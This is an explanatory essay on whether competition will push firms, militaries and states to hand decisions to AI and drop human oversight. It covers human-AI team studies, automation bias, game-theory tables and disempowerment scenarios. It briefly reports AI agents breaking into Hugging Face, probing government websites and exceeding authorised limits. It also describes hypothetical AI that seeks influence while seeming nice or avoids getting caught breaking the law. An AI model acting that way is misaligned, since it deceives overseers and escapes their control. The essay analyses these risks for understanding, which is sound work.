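It is hard to tell whether radiologists were right to override the AI. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. That figure does not measure how often the radiologists were wrong, because treatment may have dissolved some clots and doctors do not choose patients for a second scan at random.

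### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, teams scored higher than people alone, by 0.64, but lower than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. These figures are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

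That average combines two opposite results. The team beat both the people and the AI working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the result by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows both patterns with AI systems that were each right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, reviewers will tend to become relatively worse at judging when to trust an AI as it overtakes them.

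Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. The same three researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. Its first results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 420 papers and show a similar pattern. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trail whichever is better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

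This is good evidence that people often fail to get the full benefit of AI, but weaker evidence that they are a hindrance. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 compared teams with unaided people. If people alone did better than the AI alone, and the team did worse than the people, then the AI was the hindrance. AI agents also did nearly all the reading and extraction, and the researchers checked the agents' final work on only 30 papers at each stage.

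How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI offered an answer and a person made the final decision. In the 2026 analysis, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the task is promising but unproven. Still, an employer whose reviewers make the result worse could try giving them a different part of the job before removing them.

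### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine is a useful test because specialists can judge the answers and a wrong one can hurt a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American generalist physicians six written cases each, based on real questions doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient, and an automated grader compared the physicians' plans with those ratings.

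The physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than leading AI models did alone. In the chats, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans, which may explain the shortfall. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, so they knew things the AI had missed. In the bottle factory's notation, *T* was below *M* but could have been above it.

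The gap may look larger than it would in a clinic. The grader was strict about omissions, and some physicians may not have thought it was their job to spell out advice and follow-up visits, although their instructions asked for both. Doctors in a clinic can also ask the patient questions, which a written case does not allow.

Earlier trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more recent randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements helped the doctors, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

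### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess players have been teaming up with computers since the 1990s. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, then world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better way of working with the computers. For years afterwards, people cited the result as proof that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

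Chess programs then became far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and the main federation allows them to use programs, most games between top players now end in draws. That suggests a skilled player adds little to a modern program, but nobody has measured this well, because strong programs rarely play the best teams of a person and a program under controlled conditions. On this evidence, the player is closer to unneeded than to a hindrance. With only seconds for each move, she would be a hindrance because she could not read the program's suggestions in time.

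Pairing a person with a chess program seems to have improved play for a while, with the benefit then fading. The same might happen in other work, although few jobs have a measure that captures what people want as fully as winning does in chess.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who stops making bad overrides may have stopped checking. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, attributes it to people's habit of avoiding mental effort. It cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's mistaken diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

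*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

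These figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals, since few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But they show that experience only partly protects people. A better product's remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to catch. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make doctors more likely to let a mistake through, because they have learned to trust the system.

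Doctors can trust AI too little or too much. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Telling people to trust AI more would reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

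One possible remedy is for the AI to explain its answers, but studies conflict on whether this helps. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, but in their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Perhaps chatbots give better explanations than earlier systems did, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone of a wrong answer.

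When radiologists' rejections of AI findings fell from 30% to 12%, the radiologists may have learned that the tool was good, or automation bias may have made them less vigilant. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. The software company's approvals without comment are ambiguous in the same way. At the extreme, a reviewer who approves everything spends her five hours without changing the result.

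### Work that AI cannot yet finish alone

The experiments above mostly involve short tasks with a known answer. Longer work gives people more to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the AI agents used by the company's researchers now put in 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Yet over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

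OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering. The figure does not quite prove that, since some interventions may have been unnecessary and an AI classifier counted them. It also combines data from half a year in which the agents were improving, so it may be out of date for the newest ones. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were already a hindrance in this kind of work. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to hold back progress. This is similar to the delay example, except that the slow step is judgement instead of approval.

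Researchers outside the companies removed human help altogether. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and credits for running experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

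The two agents did all the engineering without help but struggled with judgement. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts, and those reviews found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research. Having a person tell them on the second day to start again would have taken an hour of her time and might have been worth far more.

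Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when tested on one of the papers, so the problem was probably not specific to one system. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

### Rare disasters

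A reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth employing if she might prevent a disaster. Suppose she handles 10,000 cases a year and lowers accuracy from 95% to 91%, which adds 400 mistakes. If an ordinary mistake costs $100 and her salary is $60,000, she costs the firm $100,000 a year. But if one of those cases is a disaster that would cost $10 million, a 1% chance that she stops it is enough to cover her cost. A manager who looks only at average accuracy would dismiss her, because the disaster changes it by only 0.01 percentage points.

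The argument for keeping a person because she might catch a rare disaster is easy to abuse, since it can justify keeping almost anybody. It depends on how likely she is to notice the disaster, and automation bias suggests that people are bad at noticing what they almost never see. A firm can't measure that likelihood quickly from experience, because at one disaster a year it would take a century to observe a hundred. Airports instead test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans, and other employers could plant errors in the same way.

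In medicine, Wu and colleagues found that between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice unchanged. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as a crucial test that the AI never suggested. A reviewer who only checks whether each suggestion is sensible will miss them. To catch them, she has to work out what should be there, which takes longer and brings back the delay. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so refusing AI advice isn't a safe default where specialists are scarce.

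A firm could also use a second AI as the reviewer. Wu and colleagues found that AI models could improve one another's medical advice if a strong model made the final decision, and that models from different companies did better together than one company's models reviewing their own work. An AI reviewer is fast and does not get bored, so a firm with fast-moving rivals will be tempted to use one. A person is still valuable where the models share a blind spot, or where the machines have been given the wrong goal, as in Wiener's bottle factory. In those cases, someone has to be able to stop the machines, and the off-switch game models when a machine would let a person do so.

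## Why would organisations hand decisions to AI?

The owner of a bottle factory can keep a manager who slows production as long as he is willing to pay for the delay. According to premise 3, he will not be willing for long, because rivals who have removed such managers will undercut him. He will remove the manager even if his figures leave out something people care about, such as burns on the bottling line. The argument does not require anyone to dislike human managers or want machines to rule.

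### Four pressures on employers

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons for firms to hand AI authority as well as routine tasks. The most obvious is competition. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that firms that insist on strict human oversight eventually can't keep up.

AI is also easy to copy. A good factory manager needs years of training and can run one factory. Once software can manage a factory, its owner can use copies to manage a hundred, provided there is enough compute, and the software can run day and night. Investors will therefore favour firms that can grow without hiring.

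A third reason is that the law burdens employers more than it burdens users of AI. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and costs her employer $60,000 after payroll taxes and insurance. Replacing her with $55,000 software saves the firm money, even though the software costs more than her wage. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". That is less true where laws reserve certain decisions for people, but employers still pay no payroll tax on software.

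Finally, the expectation of automation discourages training. If hospitals expect AI to read scans by 2035, they will train fewer radiologists now, and students will choose other careers. Hospitals will then have few people who can check the AI in 2035, even if the forecast was wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms are hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, which may already be creating a similar shortage, whatever the firms' reasons.

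Only the first of these pressures depends on competition. Even a monopoly would save money by copying software and avoiding payroll taxes, so weaker competition would slow the handover of decisions to AI but might not stop it.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds an assumption he thinks the argument needs, that owners will let AI systems act without their direct control because waiting for a person's instructions is inefficient. He also doubts that compulsory human oversight would change much, because a reviewer who does not understand a decision and expects to lose her job if she argues or causes delays will probably approve it.

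### The military version

Armed forces have an even stronger reason to value speed. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that commanders in an arms race will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. A commander who turns down the better system may look irresponsible.

Their main counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job was to report incoming missiles. In September 1983 the warning system reported five American launches. Petrov broke procedure and called it a false alarm, which it was: sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites. Petrov was a hindrance by any measure of speed or obedience, but he may have prevented a nuclear war. Although one case cannot show that officers usually judge well, it shows how much a performance measure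 can leave out.

Keeping a person in the loop helps little if that person has to act on whatever the machine reports. Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this with two versions of a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In the first, two countries set their detection systems to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one system starts a war. In the second, people give the order to retaliate, but they have public instructions to do so whenever the system reports an attack, so the same malfunction still starts a war.

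Governments might even give up this freedom on purpose. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their drone fleets. A small border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses one of the other side's red lines. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it technically difficult and fear looking weak to voters.

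Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist on human control of its *enemies'* weapons, because an enemy officer may show compassion or doubt, while an automated system might pursue its military objective without either. Such control would be hard to verify. A Cold War treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI, and if they see an officer at a desk, they cannot tell whether the officer makes decisions or only approves the AI's.

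### A game with two firms

Suppose two competing firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep human oversight of their AI systems. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops oversight | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If organisation B keeps oversight, organisation A earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops oversight, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping oversight whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop it and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 if they had kept it.

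Now suppose that a firm without oversight has to pay an average of 2 in compensation for the harm its systems cause.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A drops oversight | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping oversight now earns A more whatever B does. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B also keeps it, and 1 rather than 0 if B drops it. Any average cost above 1 would be enough, but courts do not catch every careless firm. If only one in ten pays, the bill has to be 20 to average 2 per careless firm, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying it.

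Firms that compete for years might keep oversight without a court to enforce it. Suppose each firm keeps oversight until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops oversight first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so keeping oversight is better for it if it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. This only works if each firm can see whether the other still keeps oversight, and seeing this is also the main difficulty for Fujimoto and Benz's proposal. Countries are worse off than firms because no court can reliably make a powerful state pay.

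The result also depends on the profits in the first table. If customers distrust unsupervised AI, a firm that drops oversight alone might earn 2.5 instead of 4. Each firm would then want to do whatever the other does, and both could keep oversight without any law. This may describe work in which people still catch many mistakes. Or both firms might earn 5 after dropping oversight because all the harm falls on outsiders. They would not be trapped then, and would have no reason to welcome a rule that restrained them both. Liability could still help by making them count the harm to others.

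### From two firms to a whole economy

Several writers have asked what would happen if nearly every organisation faced choices like these. The earliest of the four best-known scenarios is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

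Alexander is not sure this could happen. In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, so the two could trade forever without a human customer. But the first companies in any economy have to sell to people, and the next ones have to sell to those companies. Nobody would pay to set up a useless loop, so it would have to form by accident. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply on the economics blog Consulting by RPM, adds that the loop needs iron ore, which mine owners can refuse to sell. This is a good objection as long as governments protect the owners' property.

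Alexander thinks long supply chains are a more plausible route. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine may do something no customer wants. For example, if each link preserved 99% of the customer's purpose, only 37% would remain after a hundred links.

Critch's "production web" scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that automate more of their decisions make deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another. They also sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives threaten them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up or destroys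 the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, but the ending does not change. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If competition works the same way, fixing one company or AI system will not help much, because another will take its place.

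Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow failure, AI becomes very good at whatever organisations can measure, and human judgement cannot compete with strategies that machines have refined by trial and error. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they influence the world. In the sudden failure, training has produced some systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems fail together, and people cannot regain control.

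*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how a company might give up oversight. In its scenario, managers check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without having to correct it, they stop checking to save money. They then give it vaguer instructions, such as to create a new marketing campaign based on past successes, and eventually give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

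A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than these managers suppose. A system that makes an average of one serious mistake per 250 decisions has a 37% chance of getting through 250 decisions without any, so a firm that stops checking after such a run will often have been lucky.

| Scenario | Why people lose control | Do the AI systems seek power? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Each replacement raises profits | No | An economy that serves nobody, which he considers unlikely |
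| Christiano | Machines pursue measurable goals better than people can | Only in the sudden part | People lose influence gradually, or many systems fail at once |
| Critch | Companies and countries that automate less fall behind | Not necessarily | Industry destroys what people need to live |
| Hendrycks | Firms cut oversight and copy the most successful systems | Yes, because such systems spread | Systems indifferent to people shape the future |

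Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about whether making AI systems try to do what their users want would prevent the disaster. Christiano presents his scenario as what happens if researchers fail to do this. Critch thinks that succeeding would not be enough, because companies could still use obedient systems to outcompete one another until people had no influence left. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve the systems.

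### How fast would careful firms lose?

Critch's scenario requires careful firms to fall behind quickly, which depends on how much their care costs. Suppose careful firms spend 5% of their profits on protecting people and reinvest the other 95%, while ruthless firms reinvest 99%. If a firm's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, the careful firms will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the ruthless ones have grown 10,000-fold. The careful firms' size relative to the ruthless firms would have fallen by less than a third, and governments would have had a very long time to respond.

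Human approval could slow a firm's growth far more than that. In the example where a manager needs five hours to approve an AI's work, removing her made the job 3.6 times faster. If keeping such a manager also divided a firm's growth rate by 3.6, the firm would grow only about 13-fold while its rivals grew 10,000-fold.

Competition puts much more pressure on organisations to stop waiting for human decisions than to cut spending on human welfare. A rich automated economy might easily afford to feed everyone, even if consulting them put organisations at a serious competitive disadvantage. Excluding people from decisions in this way would be relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, but it would not by itself lead to the starvation in Critch's story.

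### Is market competition like natural selection?

Unlike the others, Hendrycks thinks competition will change the character of AI systems as well as the number of jobs they do. Natural selection occurs where individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI meets these conditions because firms use different systems, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers abandon systems that perform badly.

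Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other firms copy it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, though the AI need not have selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. The claim that selfish AI will spread is easier to defend under such a broad definition, but it is also less alarming.

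*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticises Hendrycks for offering only a verbal argument where biologists and economists would build a model. A very simple model shows what his conclusion depends on. Suppose ruthless AI systems earn 5% more than honest ones in each product cycle, firms copy systems in proportion to their earnings, and ruthless systems start with 1% of the market.

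If nobody detects ruthless systems, they reach half the market after about 94 cycles. If customers detect and withdraw 2% of them each cycle, they take about 161 cycles. If customers withdraw 10%, ruthless systems die out. The break-even rate is just under 5%, so the outcome depends on whether people can recognise the systems they don't want.

The length of a cycle also matters. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems could one day modify themselves many times an hour. At one modification an hour, 94 cycles take about four days, compared with more than 23 years at one new product every three months.

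In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above, and that domestication is a better comparison for AI than life in the wild. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but breeders could favour the dogs that obeyed them. The two philosophers make this argument together although Friederich, according to Boudry's summary of the paper, is much more worried about AI than Boudry is.

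The comparison with domestication is convincing for AI in 2026, when people still decide which systems to train, sell and copy. But breeders can choose harmful traits, as they did when they bred dogs to fight. Similarly, a company that selects for obedient AI may get a system that serves its owner at everyone else's expense. The comparison therefore weakens premise 3 much less than it weakens Hendrycks's claim that AI will turn against its owners.

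Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. Christiano warns that if developers reward systems for seeming nice, a system that seeks influence will learn to seem nice. In the simple model, the detection rate would fall as the systems improved. Domesticated animals can escape too, a possibility that the title of Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) plays down. The equivalent for AI would be letting AI systems decide which AI systems to build and copy. People would then no longer do the selecting, and Hendrycks's comparison with nature would become much more accurate. How likely that is depends on how much of this work people delegate.

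### How much had organisations delegated by 2026?

AI companies have delegated a good deal of their own research to AI. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may be too generous. A constant bias would not explain so steep a rise, though a change in how the models rated the work might.

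AI developers can delegate work to AI unusually easily because their employees understand the technology, they have plenty of compute, and much of their work is software that they can test. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, looks at companies more broadly and reports that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not risen since the previous year.

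These figures are consistent with either side. If most companies have gained nothing from AI, their rivals are under little pressure to copy them. But competition can also pass the gains on to customers, so that every company adopts AI and none becomes more profitable, much as both firms in the game end up with 2. Market shares would be more informative than profits, because premise 3 implies that companies with less oversight will take customers from the others. McKinsey's figures also count companies that use agents, but an agent may do a lot of work without making any important decisions.

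### What the developers did under pressure

AI developers are a good test of premise 3, because they compete fiercely and warn publicly that their own products could be dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing such dangers. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This change closely matches the two-firm game, in which a firm that holds back alone earns the lowest profit in the table.

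Later in the year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI paused or delayed some of their work though no law required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, reports that the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

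In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the simplest version of premise 3, in which competition keeps every company from stopping. Giving up a product launch is expensive for a company with strong rivals. But they fit quite well with the version of the game that includes liability. An AI that attacks other organisations can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a developer might pause out of self-interest alone. Most of the pauses followed an incident that outsiders already knew about or were likely to discover.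 Harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of people who know how to check an AI's work, would create much less pressure to stop.

The pauses also affected training and testing more than the delegation of everyday decisions. Anthropic's figure for research led by Claude rose to 26% in the same month the company suspended its riskier training environments. A developer that stayed paused while a rival overtook it would be better evidence against premise 3. OpenAI's September pause could become such a case, because the company has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards.

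## Would states still serve citizens they do not need?

A government cannot dismiss citizens it does not need, as a company can dismiss workers, but it can stop educating them, protecting them or listening to them. Premise 4 is that governments would gradually do this once AI could raise revenue, fight and administer without ordinary people. If the premise is wrong, life after paid work might be quite comfortable, because people could live on public money and vote to increase it.

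### Rights in exchange for taxes and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war shaped the states of Europe. Rulers needed money and soldiers to fight their rivals, so they had to bargain with the people who could provide them, and they granted rights and representation as part of the bargain. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's work to argue that governments later funded schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They argue that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan also had to invest in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

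David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger economies and better armies than their rivals.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand a say in how rulers spent the money. Harsh taxes there provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. A ruler's need for money may give people something to bargain with, but they also have to be able to organise.

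### Taxes, and why governments pay for schools

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ties between governments and citizens that AI could loosen: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If AI did most of the work, more of the revenue would come from company profits, and governments would have less to gain from a healthy, well-educated population.

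Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%. Schooling a person costs it 10,000 a year, spread over their working life, and raises what they produce by 50,000 a year. The government collects an extra 15,000 a year in tax, which is 5,000 more than the schooling costs. If competition from AI cuts the gain in output to 20,000, the extra tax falls to 6,000, and schooling no longer pays for itself.

| Extra output per person each year | Extra tax at 30% | Government's gain after schooling costs | Country's gain after schooling costs |
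|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 33,333 | 10,000 | 0 | 23,333 |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, schooling still adds twice as much to the economy as it costs. A government that answers to voters would keep paying for it, while one that cared only about revenue would stop, unless it raised the tax rate to 50% to break even or covered the loss by taxing AI. Rulers also have other reasons to run schools, such as teaching children to be loyal. But the revenue motive for funding schools could disappear while the schools were still well worth having.

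### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments depend on police officers and soldiers to enforce their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence protects citizens in two ways. Forces that come from the population may overthrow a government that mistreats their families, or let others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would do neither unless someone had designed them to, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

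The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders has never protected citizens reliably, since human soldiers have carried out many massacres. But a ruler who wants to order a massacre has to worry about whether the soldiers will obey. AI could ease that worry long before it replaced every soldier. A ruler who needs 1,000 loyal operators to hold a capital city can choose them much more carefully than one who needs 100,000 troops.

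### When human input counts as error or delay

Officials also decide how the law works in practice. A tax inspector can give a struggling shopkeeper more time to pay, and a judge can find that a rule was never meant for the case in front of her. The same freedom lets officials take bribes and favour their friends, so citizens might gain from handing some of this work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that doing so could reduce petty corruption and make public services more efficient. They add that the change would appeal to rulers because AI systems under their control would not build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience.

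An agency could come to treat citizens as a source of error or delay without any hostility towards them. A benefits office, for example, might measure how quickly it decides claims and how consistently it applies its rules. Software might decide each claim in a minute, while an appeal to a human panel takes six weeks. If one claimant in a hundred appeals, the average case takes about ten hours, and appeals account for nearly all of that time. Whenever the panel overturns a decision, the office records an inconsistency. A manager who wants better figures will make it harder to appeal. Public consultation on new rules would look just as wasteful once software could rewrite the rules overnight.

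Australia had a similar experience with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, its Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income, and left them to disprove the debts it calculated. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies in recipients' income themselves. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from over 400,000 people before legal challenges ended the scheme, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023. Australians were able to stop it because lawyers, judges and journalists outside the agency took up their complaints. If those people had also relied on software that treated the agency's figures as correct, the scheme might have lasted much longer.

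### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) build a general theory from these incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money through work and taxes, and because they affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. The "curse" is that organisations that can rely on AI lose their incentive to invest in people.

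The model for this risk is the rentier state. A government funded by oil needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, but its income barely depends on whether most children can read. *The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why AI could weaken a government's incentive to serve its citizens more than oil does. Oil eventually runs out, so an oil-rich government has good reason to develop other industries. Oil-rich governments also still need people to run their armies and ministries, but AI could replace those people too.

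The theory also implies that human jobs can disappear even when people want humans to do them. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that preference will not keep teachers employed if the government stops funding schools and the parents have no income.

Rulers had such alternatives to taxation long before oil. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a defender of the theory quotes research by the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Latin America. Wars there left governments short of money, as they had in Europe, but most did not tax their own people more. Peru sold guano, a valuable fertiliser, and abolished other taxes. Its rulers could then govern with very little contact with society, which is roughly what Tilly's argument would predict.

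But rentier states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

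Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this, but doubt that the threat would protect people for long. A ruler who builds hospitals out of fear can return to repression later, and AI would help him detect a revolt early.

Another participant in the discussion thought Drago and Laine put too much weight on slow economic forces, because a coup, propaganda campaign or lobbying effort that used AI could take people's power away much sooner. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. Both points could be right, but they would call for different precautions, since a country might have decades to adjust its tax system and only hours to stop a coup.

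*The Intelligence Curse* also proposes a warning sign that governments are losing their financial dependence on workers. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. The warning sign would be a rise in that share towards 75%, which is roughly the share of revenue that the paper says Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

### What oil has done to democracy

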